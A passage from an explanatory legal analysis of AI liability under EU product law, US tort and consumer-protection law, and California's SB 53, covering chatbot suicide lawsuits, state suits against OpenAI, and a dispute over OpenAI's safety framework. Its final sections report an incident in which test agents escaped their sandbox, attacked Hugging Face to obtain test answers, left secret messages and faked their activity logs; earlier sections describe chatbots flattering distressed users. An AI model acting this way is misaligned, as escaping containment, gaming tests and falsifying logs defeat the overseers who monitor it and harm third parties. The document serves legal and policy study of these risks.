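The standard is the safety that the public at large is entitled to expect, not what the injured person expected. A court must consider all the circumstances, including nine factors that the directive lists without ranking them.

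| Factor | Example for a chatbot |
|---|---|
| Presentation, design and instructions | The company advertises it for homework |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | Lonely people confide in it |
| Ability to keep learning after release | Its memory of past chats makes it agree with a user more and more |
| Effect of other products used with it | It follows instructions on a malicious web page |
| When the product left the maker's control | The company still updates it, so it has not yet left |
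| Legal safety requirements, including cybersecurity | It breaches a duty in the AI Act |
| Recalls and other safety measures | The company has already withdrawn the same version |
| Needs of the intended users | The company sells it to schools |
| Failure to prevent damage, if that is its purpose | A crisis-support bot misses a clear threat of suicide |

The factor on learning matters because makers could usually escape liability for defects that arose after sale. Suppose the robot lawnmower learns from its owner's garden that small moving shapes are usually cats, which run away, and stops braking for them. It then injures a toddler. The company can't defend itself by showing that the mower braked properly when it left the factory, because the directive removes this defense for defects due to software within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates has that control, and it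 can also be liable for failing to send an update needed for safety.

Because foreseeable use counts, a company can't limit its liability just by describing a narrow intended purpose, as it sometimes can under the AI Act's high-risk rules. It can't exclude liability in its terms of service either. It has a defense if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defense will be hard to use for failures already described in published research.

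The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage. The AI Act's high-risk duties could therefore help injured people win compensation once those duties apply in December 2027.

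The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. An applicant whom the CV tool wrongly rejects has suffered none of these and would have to sue under another law.

### Two American tests for a bad design

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and states use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when it is used in an intended or foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits. Many states also require the injured person to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the harm.

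Suppose a chatbot company could add a feature that stops a role-play and offers a crisis line when a user describes a plan for suicide. In this invented example, the feature would cost $3 million a year, prevent 30 serious injuries and wrongly interrupt 40,000 conversations. Under the risk-utility test, a jury would weigh the injuries prevented against the money and the interruptions, and would probably find the chatbot defective without the feature. If the feature prevented one injury and interrupted four million conversations, the company would have a better case. Under the consumer-expectations test, the jury would decide whether ordinary users expect a chatbot to encourage such a plan, and wouldn't need these figures.

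Expectations can also fall. Once most people know that chatbots invent facts, a company can argue that no ordinary consumer expects accurate answers. This argument is harder to make under the EU's wording, because people may be entitled to expect more safety than they actually do.

Neither test depends on what the developer intended. A chatbot that flatters unstable users is equally defective whether its developer wanted flattery or tried to train it away. In the United States, claimants usually attack a misaligned model's design, even though the law has a separate category, manufacturing defects, for products that depart from their maker's intended design. They do so because the typical manufacturing defect is one cracked bottle in a good batch, whereas every copy of a model is the same.

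### The ban on deceptive claims

Federal law prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, and states have their own versions. Under Florida's test, as quoted in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI, a deceptive act is a statement, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. A court can apply this test by comparing the product with the company's account of it, without deciding how safe a chatbot should be. California's SB 53 similarly bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

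Advertising is easiest to compare with a product's performance when the claim is a number. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban, acted against Workado, a company that had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general content. The agency has moved more slowly on chatbots. It opened an inquiry into their effects on children in September 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots*, but an inquiry only collects information and doesn't accuse any company of wrongdoing.

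Claims about safety are harder to disprove. Florida's complaint quotes OpenAI's definition of safety, "the practice of enabling AI's positive impacts by mitigating the negative ones". A company can mitigate a harm and still cause plenty of it, so OpenAI promises very little with this definition. Florida has stronger grounds for challenging OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT "helps keep teens safe by default" and for alleging that the company misrepresented its safety testing. Internal records could show which tests OpenAI ran. The ban gives companies a reason to make vaguer promises, although leaving out a serious danger can also be deceptive.

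### One claim, from allegation to proof

In November 2025 the family of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in Los Angeles. They allege that ChatGPT, after its upgrade to GPT-4o, caused his mental illness and death, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025). Their suit is included in the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), an order on coordinating such suits. The National Law Review reports that the plaintiffs in these cases also allege that OpenAI released ChatGPT without adequately testing how its "sycophantic design", its tendency to flatter and agree, affects users' mental health.

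The family's product claims depend first on whether ChatGPT counts as a product. Courts have typically viewed software as a service, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) found it unclear in March whether they would extend strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, to language models. The leading decision so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a 14-year-old who died by suicide after becoming attached to a chatbot. On May 21, 2025, a federal judge in Florida rejected the company's argument that software isn't a tangible good, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports. Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) note in *Is an AI Chatbot a “Product”?* that the ruling treats the app as a product if the defect arises from its design, but not if it arises from ideas or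 expressions within the app.

That limit is difficult to apply to a language model. A missing age check is plainly a matter of design, but a sentence encouraging despair looks like expression, even though the company's training made it likely. Google relies on this ambiguity in defending a lawsuit by a father who blames its Gemini chatbot for his son's suicide. According to MLex's *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide* (2026), Google argues that the father's claims are really about the chatbot's output, and that product law was made for tangible goods and shouldn't extend to ideas because that would raise free-speech questions. This objection is strong when a claim rests on one offensive answer, but weaker when it rests on a tendency across thousands of conversations, because a developer can measure that tendency before release and train the model to reduce it.

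The Shamblin family would then have to prove a defect. Under the consumer-expectations test, their best evidence would probably be the conversation itself. Under the risk-utility test, they would need evidence that a safer design was feasible, such as an earlier model that flattered users less or a rule that ended dangerous conversations.

Causation may be the hardest part. An American civil claimant generally has to show that the defect more likely than not caused the harm, and severe depression has many causes. Suppose a study found that a flattering design multiplied users' risk of suicide by R. The share of deaths among those users that the design caused would be:

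(R − 1) / R

The share is one third if R is 1.5, so statistics alone would not be enough, but two thirds if R is 3. Families suing over chatbots have better evidence than most people who sue over a chemical, because the logs record what the user confided and what the chatbot answered. But the logs can also help the company, for example if they show that the chatbot repeatedly urged the user to get help. Under the EU directive, a court would presume causation once the claimant proved the defect and showed that the harm was typical of it.

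The Shamblin claim hasn't reached this stage of proof. *Garcia* won't provide an example either, because Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle it in January 2026. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026) says questions of injury, causation and feasible alternative designs still limit such claims. It also says there is no settled role for the First Amendment or Section 230, a law that shields websites from liability for other people's content.

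### The states' suits against OpenAI

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The complaint also names the chief executive, Sam Altman, and has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and public nuisance. Florida pleads both American tests for defective design and also argues that safer alternatives existed, so it could win on any of the three. It asks the court to prohibit further misrepresentation and impose penalties of up to $10,000 per willful violation. The state alleges that tens of thousands of ChatGPT users in Florida are under 13. If a court counted 20,000 of them as one willful violation each, the maximum penalty would be $200 million.

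Eight more states sued OpenAI separately on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. The states allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. They also cite agents that acted against users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count on OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

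Some of these states also want courts to restrict self-improving models unless their alignment with human values "can be demonstrated", according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Such an order would give alignment more legal force than any article of the EU AI Act gives it, but a judge would have no accepted test of alignment to apply.

OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, and it called for industry-wide policies (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) adds that all the alleged incidents may have happened before August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. This timing could weaken the case for an order changing the current product, but not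 the claims for past harm. Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, found in October that some of the new protections didn't work as intended.

California followed with a lawsuit on November 16. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public. Texas has also sued OpenAI and Altman under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

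| Case | Latest reported step |
|---|---|
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Design claim survived in May 2025; settlement agreed in January 2026 |
| *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | Coordinated with other ChatGPT suits in San Francisco |
| Father's suit against Google over Gemini | Google asked the court to dismiss it in May 2026 |
| Florida v. OpenAI | Filed in June 2026; pending in October |
| Eight states v. OpenAI | Filed on October 14, 2026 in eight state courts |
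| California v. OpenAI | Filed on November 16, 2026 |

### Flexible law that mostly arrives late

Nobody has to update these older laws for each new kind of AI. *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, by the privacy group EPIC, stresses that no law has an AI exemption. These older laws also cover individual tragedies that fall far below the thresholds in laws on catastrophic risk.

This flexibility leaves companies uncertain about what the law requires. A developer can't look up how much flattery makes a chatbot defective, and courts may give it conflicting answers. Florida and the eight states have brought many of the same claims in nine state courts. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a federal suit that is going ahead although another firm has sued over the same deaths in California. Settlements can change a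 product faster than a verdict but leave the law unclear. In August, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children in an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state, but Fortune notes that these measures don't bind its competitors.

Courts can sometimes act before the worst harm occurs. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a San Francisco judge kept his account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs. But she could name a specific person and an immediate danger. Lawyers interviewed for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* were skeptical about suing over a catastrophe that hasn't happened. Public nuisance claims like California's may avoid this problem, because a state can seek to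 stop a danger to the public without waiting for each victim to sue.

Damages also deter catastrophes poorly, because a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in assets runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the developer's expected payment is only 1% of $20 billion, or $200 million. The threat of damages therefore gives it no reason to spend more than $200 million to remove the risk, even though society would gain if it spent up to $10 billion.

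## California's SB 53: safety as keeping to a published plan

Because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns, California's legislators looked for duties that would apply before a catastrophe. Their first bill, SB 1047, would have required AI developers to take reasonable care to prevent one, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which requires each large developer to publish its own safety plan and keep to it.

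### From reasonable care to a published plan

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047. SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The bill's definition of "critical harm" included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from criminal conduct by a model with little human oversight.

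Courts would have had to decide how much care such dangers require. Learned Hand's formula compares the cost of a safeguard with the expected loss it would prevent. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million and might prevent a catastrophe costing $50 billion. If the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $50 million and a careful developer pays for the safeguard. At 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 million and the developer can skip it. Courts have no record of past AI catastrophes to help them choose between these estimates.

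Newsom's veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, raised a different objection, that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security". He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report SB 53 is meant to implement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 also applies only to the largest models, so it doesn't meet his objection. It differs from the vetoed bill mainly in what developers have to do.

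| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Mass casualties, or at least $500 million in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent the harm | Publish a safety plan, follow it and don't mislead anyone about it |
| Who sets the standard of care | Ultimately the courts | The developer |
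| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |

SB 53 became weaker as it moved through the legislature. An earlier version, described in a previous analysis by the same committee, set the threshold at 100 deaths and let the attorney general redefine which developers the law covered. Lowering the number of deaths widened the law, but most of the later changes narrowed it. According to the committee, legislators removed the independent audits due to start in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million a year. The AI company Anthropic supported the bill, while several business groups opposed it or asked for amendments.

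### What a developer has to publish

The law covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations for the first training run and another 1.5 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.05 × 10^26 and the law applies.

Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue need a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. They must "write, implement, comply with" and publish the plan, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used inside the company evades oversight. The law doesn't specify what the thresholds or safeguards should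 be.

This makes a precise promise riskier for a company than a vague one. Suppose one company promises not to release any model that completes more than 3 of 10 steps in making a toxin until two outside teams have failed to bypass its safeguards. A second company promises to "review the results and apply safeguards as appropriate". Both build a model that completes 4 steps. The first company breaks the law if it releases its model after only one outside team has tested the safeguards. The second company can probably release its model with no outside testing.

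The first company could also change its plan, but it would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Read literally, the law would allow it to weaken the plan on March 1, release the model on March 2 and publish the new plan on March 31.

The ban on misleading statements limits this freedom somewhat. No covered developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not mislead about whether it follows its plan. Outsiders will often struggle to catch such statements, because companies can redact trade secrets and security details and send their assessments of internal use to the state confidentially. The law therefore protects employees responsible for safety who report violations, although legislators removed contractors from this protection.

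### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The safety plan has to deal with "catastrophic risk", which has several parts. The risk must be foreseeable and material. The developer's model must "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and the harm must come from a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident:

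- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available in substantially similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

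The casualty and damage figures form an absolute threshold, but several large harms fall outside the definition or near its edge.

| Invented case | Catastrophic risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a nerve agent that could kill 60 people | Yes | Listed conduct on a sufficient scale |
| A model repeats a weapons recipe from a public textbook | No | Public information |
| An unsupervised agent commits 10,000 separate frauds of $200,000 each | Unclear | The total is $2 billion, but perhaps not from a single incident |
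| An agent running a power grid cuts off a hospital by mistake, and 60 patients die | Probably not | A mistake isn't murder, and the agent hasn't evaded control |
| A flattering chatbot contributes to 60 suicides over a year | No | No single incident |
| An agent copies itself to a rented server, with no foreseeable route to mass harm | No | The possible harm is too small |

The gap in the power-grid case is surprising because the legislature mentioned catastrophic risks from malfunctions in its findings. The definition covers some malfunctions, such as a model evading control, but it seems to exclude accidents that involve neither a hostile act nor evasion.

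The last case, evading control, matters most for alignment. It counts only when it could foreseeably contribute to harm on the required scale. The harm doesn't have to happen, so a developer whose model keeps disabling its monitoring software may already have a catastrophic risk to manage if the model could also attack a hospital network. The same behavior isn't a catastrophic risk if the worst the model could do is waste computing power. NIST and the two security agencies, by contrast, don't require any harm for a "control incident".

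The words "developer or user" make the definition broader than one based only on the developer's intent. If a developer secretly trained an agent to ignore a customer's stop command, the agent would do what the developer intended but still evade the user's control. The law doesn't specify whose control matters when their orders conflict.

The exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore can't excuse a dangerous answer because a competitor's chatbot gives the same one. This avoids a weakness of the EU's comparison between models, which can exempt an old model once newer ones overtake it.

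### Terms the law leaves undefined

SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, but it doesn't define "loss of control". The term could cover an agent that ignores a stop command for two seconds, or only one that nobody can stop at all. The EU's Code of Practice at least ties the phrase to whether people can reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

The term "deceptive techniques" is equally open to interpretation. A developer must report a model that uses such techniques to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Forging an activity log is clearly deceptive, but a model that leaves a failed step out of a summary might be deceiving its developer or just summarizing badly. The law doesn't specify whether the model has to intend to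 mislead.

SB 53 doesn't define "meaningful human oversight". California's privacy agency did define human involvement in its rule on automated decisions, which it finished in the same month that Newsom signed SB 53. If an employee approves an agent's commands without reading them and the agent then attacks a bank, that rule would suggest that the oversight wasn't meaningful. But SB 53 doesn't refer to the rule, so a developer could argue otherwise.

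### Intended uses and the annual review

Before releasing a model, a developer must publish the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on use. This differs from publishing its intended behavior, since a reader who knows that a model is meant for "writing and debugging software" still doesn't know whether it should obey a stop command, refuse to write malware or report its own mistakes. Companies that sign the EU's Code give the AI Office a much fuller account of intended behavior, including how the model should rank conflicting instructions. Intended uses also have less legal effect in California than under the EU's high-risk rules, because a narrower list doesn't reduce the developer's other duties.

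The California Governor's Office (2025) described an annual review as the way to keep SB 53 up to date. By January 1, 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how simple the definitions are, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can check who is covered.

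The required review covers the definitions that determine who has duties, but not those of "catastrophic risk" or "critical safety incident". If agents start causing large accidents like the one on the power grid, the department doesn't have to recommend changing those two definitions. It only advises the legislature, so it can't change any definition itself. Legislators acknowledged in their findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

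### A disputed line in OpenAI's framework

The first public dispute over whether a developer had kept to its plan began five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It concerned OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level requires. A model reaches "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

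A table in the framework lists the risks of a High model in one column and the safeguards in the next. In the risk column, OpenAI warned that a model's ability to get around its sandbox or monitoring, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could undermine the company's control of all other risks. OpenAI defined long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for a serious cyberattack, without human direction. The safeguard column requires protection "against misalignment" for large-scale internal deployment but doesn't mention autonomy.

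On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, according to the company's safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached that level, but couldn't rule it out. The model completed 80% of a set of simulated network attacks, compared with 53% for its predecessor, and passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

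OpenAI also wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous and could give the impression that any internal deployment of a High model required misalignment safeguards. It had meant to require them only for models that also had long-range autonomy, and it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had it. The company already monitored internal use of the model after the fact, but conceded that this wouldn't be adequate for a formal report on such safeguards.

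The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the group also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. The group added that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance, and that both indirect tests and its internal experts had found no long-range autonomy.

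### Which reading was better?

The two readings differ only for a model that is High in cybersecurity but lacks long-range autonomy. OpenAI has a reasonable argument based on the purpose of the safeguards. The risk column gives the reason for them, and the danger it describes arises only if a model has autonomy.

The critics have the better argument from the text. Someone following the safeguard column as written would put the safeguards in place for every High model used internally on a large scale. OpenAI accepted that readers could reasonably read it this way, and Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no rule for interpreting a developer's plan.

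Another table in the framework is ambiguous on this point. In the row on long-range autonomy, OpenAI promised a misalignment safeguards report for any model with High capabilities in any main category. Read literally, this promise would have applied to GPT-5.3-Codex because of its biology rating alone. But since it appears in the autonomy row, OpenAI could argue that it covers only autonomous models.

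Even under OpenAI's reading, the evidence on autonomy was weak. OpenAI admitted that it had no robust test for autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. Other results in the system card were mixed. The US government's AI testing center found that the model kept making progress after tens of hours of analysis, and OpenAI saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the challenges in the security company Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

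OpenAI also treated uncertainty about the two abilities differently. It assumed that the model had High cybersecurity skills because it couldn't rule them out, but assumed that the model lacked long-range autonomy because there was no evidence of it. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have needed the safeguards under either reading.

### The good-faith exception

SB 53's ban on misleading statements doesn't apply to good-faith statements that were "reasonable under the circumstances". This exception could protect OpenAI's claim that it complied, particularly since the company disclosed its interpretation and the weakness of its tests on the day of the release.

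But the good-faith exception covers only statements. The duty to comply with the framework is in a different part of the law and has no such exception. If the Preparedness Framework was OpenAI's framework under SB 53 in February, and a court read the document as the Midas Project did, OpenAI could have broken the law while honestly believing it had complied.

The financial risk to OpenAI was small, because the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation and only the attorney general can sue for it. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project's account of the dispute, contrasts this with Anthropic's revenue, which was reportedly approaching $20 billion a year. A company of that size takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. A public finding that OpenAI had ignored its own safety rules would probably have hurt it more than the fine.

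### What happened after February

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and no public ruling has settled which reading was right. In late September, the office subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into a different event, the July breach of Hugging Face (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). KQED reports that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to disclose the breach.

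The office's announcement of its November lawsuit, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. The allegation resembles the Midas Project's charge, but the headline refers to cybersecurity incidents, not the release of GPT-5.3-Codex.

The July breach also weakened the argument about autonomy as it applies to newer models. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, says that the model that broke into Hugging Face "clearly has long-range autonomy". The breach involved later models, so it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had this autonomy five months earlier.

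OpenAI changed its legal position in May by publishing a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it designates as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its framework under the EU's Code. The document defines loss of control, which SB 53 leaves undefined, in nearly the same words as the Code. Its cybersecurity tiers repeat much of the older framework's wording, but the document has no equivalent of the disputed line. Instead, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" safeguards and keep risks at "acceptable" levels. It describes most of its loss-of-control tiers as exploratory.

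In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. If the company broke a specific promise in that older document today, the attorney general would have a harder case, because he would have to show that the company also breached the vaguer new framework or that the promise had misled people about how OpenAI manages catastrophic risk.

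In August, after the breach, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its Preparedness Framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). It also asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger security throughout development. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told him that the new duties could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but might also be necessary. A duty to monitor would at least be a requirement that a developer couldn't remove by rewriting its own plan.

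### Whether self-written rules get weaker

Johnston said that SB 53 sets a very low minimum standard because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed. Gallagher argues that the law even rewards weak plans. Anthropic had a detailed voluntary policy that tied dangerous capabilities to specific safeguards or a pause, but it published a separate document for SB 53. Gallagher finds that document much thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped the voluntary promise to pause. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), the company says the law strikes a balance by requiring strong safety practices while leaving developers flexibility.

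Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, gave another reason for such changes. He said the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the capabilities that would trigger them, although he didn't think the pressure had led Anthropic to unreasonable judgments. OpenAI faced a similar incentive in February, when a finding of long-range autonomy would have required safeguards it didn't yet have.

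Companies can dispute whether a commitment in their plan applies, even when it includes a number. Before SB 53 took effect, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode, which scored 84.6% on one test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. A spokesperson first said the earlier model's evaluations applied, then said the company had done more.

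Dean Ball, a policy analyst, defends SB 53's flexibility by arguing that AI changes too fast for legislators to write good technical standards. That is a fair objection to putting a test score in a statute, but someone other than the developer could still write the standards. Gallagher points to American accounting, where an independent board writes the rules that companies must follow and a federal agency oversees the board. No such body exists yet for AI. In the meantime, SB 53 makes developers' promises public and lets the attorney general enforce them, which is more than a voluntary framework offers.

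### How New York and Illinois changed the model

Other legislators have copied SB 53's approach, and some bills in Congress use the same thresholds for harm. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, it requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow safety frameworks.

New York's legislators first wanted a broader law. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI safety law beats New York’s to finish line* describes an earlier version that would have required developers to report any incident that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author said this could include events that hadn't yet hurt anyone. Hochul negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's.

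The final act is still stricter in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation, as in California, but rises to $3 million for later ones. The act also creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee large developers, so New York will have staff dedicated to examining these frameworks.

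Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. California's legislators had removed an audit requirement from SB 53.

An auditor could have helped in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by asking OpenAI for its drafting records and all its evidence on autonomy. But an audit against a company's own plan checks only whether the company did what it promised. The company that promised only "appropriate" safeguards could therefore pass without any outside tests, even though the company that promised two and carried out one would fail.

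## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: what counts as a reportable incident

SB 53 also requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. The first public test of that duty came in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the breach voluntarily, and it is still debatable whether the law required a report.

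OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it switched off the filters that normally stop them. It confined the agents to a test environment without internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test. As KQED explains, OpenAI had told them to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on July 16. Five days later OpenAI disclosed that the agents behind it were its own, running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it hadn't released. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later investigated. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reports from their findings that about 1,200 agents found a message board that agents were using to communicate, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

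### Three categories that require harm

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words. The definition has four categories, and the first three apply only after someone has suffered harm.

| Category | Harm required | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), changes them or copies them out | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
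| A catastrophic risk materializes | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No, because the known losses were far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the behavior must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Disputed |

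The agents had escaped OpenAI's control in any ordinary sense, but under SB 53's third category, a loss of control is reportable only if it injures someone. If the same agents had disabled a hospital's computers and a patient had been injured as a result, OpenAI would have had to report it.

### Did the agents deceive OpenAI?

An incident must meet three elements to fall into the fourth category. The first is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

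In July, Arnold and Llerena found the evidence unclear on whether the agents had tried to fool OpenAI. The agents had tried to pass the company's test with stolen answers, which looks like deception. But they might just have been using every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

In late August, METR and Redwood Research reported that agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* adds that some agents successfully falsified their transcripts.

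The messages alone are weak evidence, because agents can share notes without misleading anyone. The faked logs are much stronger evidence, because a developer relies on logs to monitor its agents. The breach now probably meets the first element, unless a court required proof that the agents intended to mislead OpenAI.

SB 53 requires reports only on frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. LawAI points out that public data doesn't establish whether the unreleased model mainly responsible for the breach exceeded that threshold. If the agents that faked the logs all ran on a model below it, OpenAI had no duty to report them, however deceptive they were.

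### Does the law exclude tests?

The second element is that the deception happened outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". KQED reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

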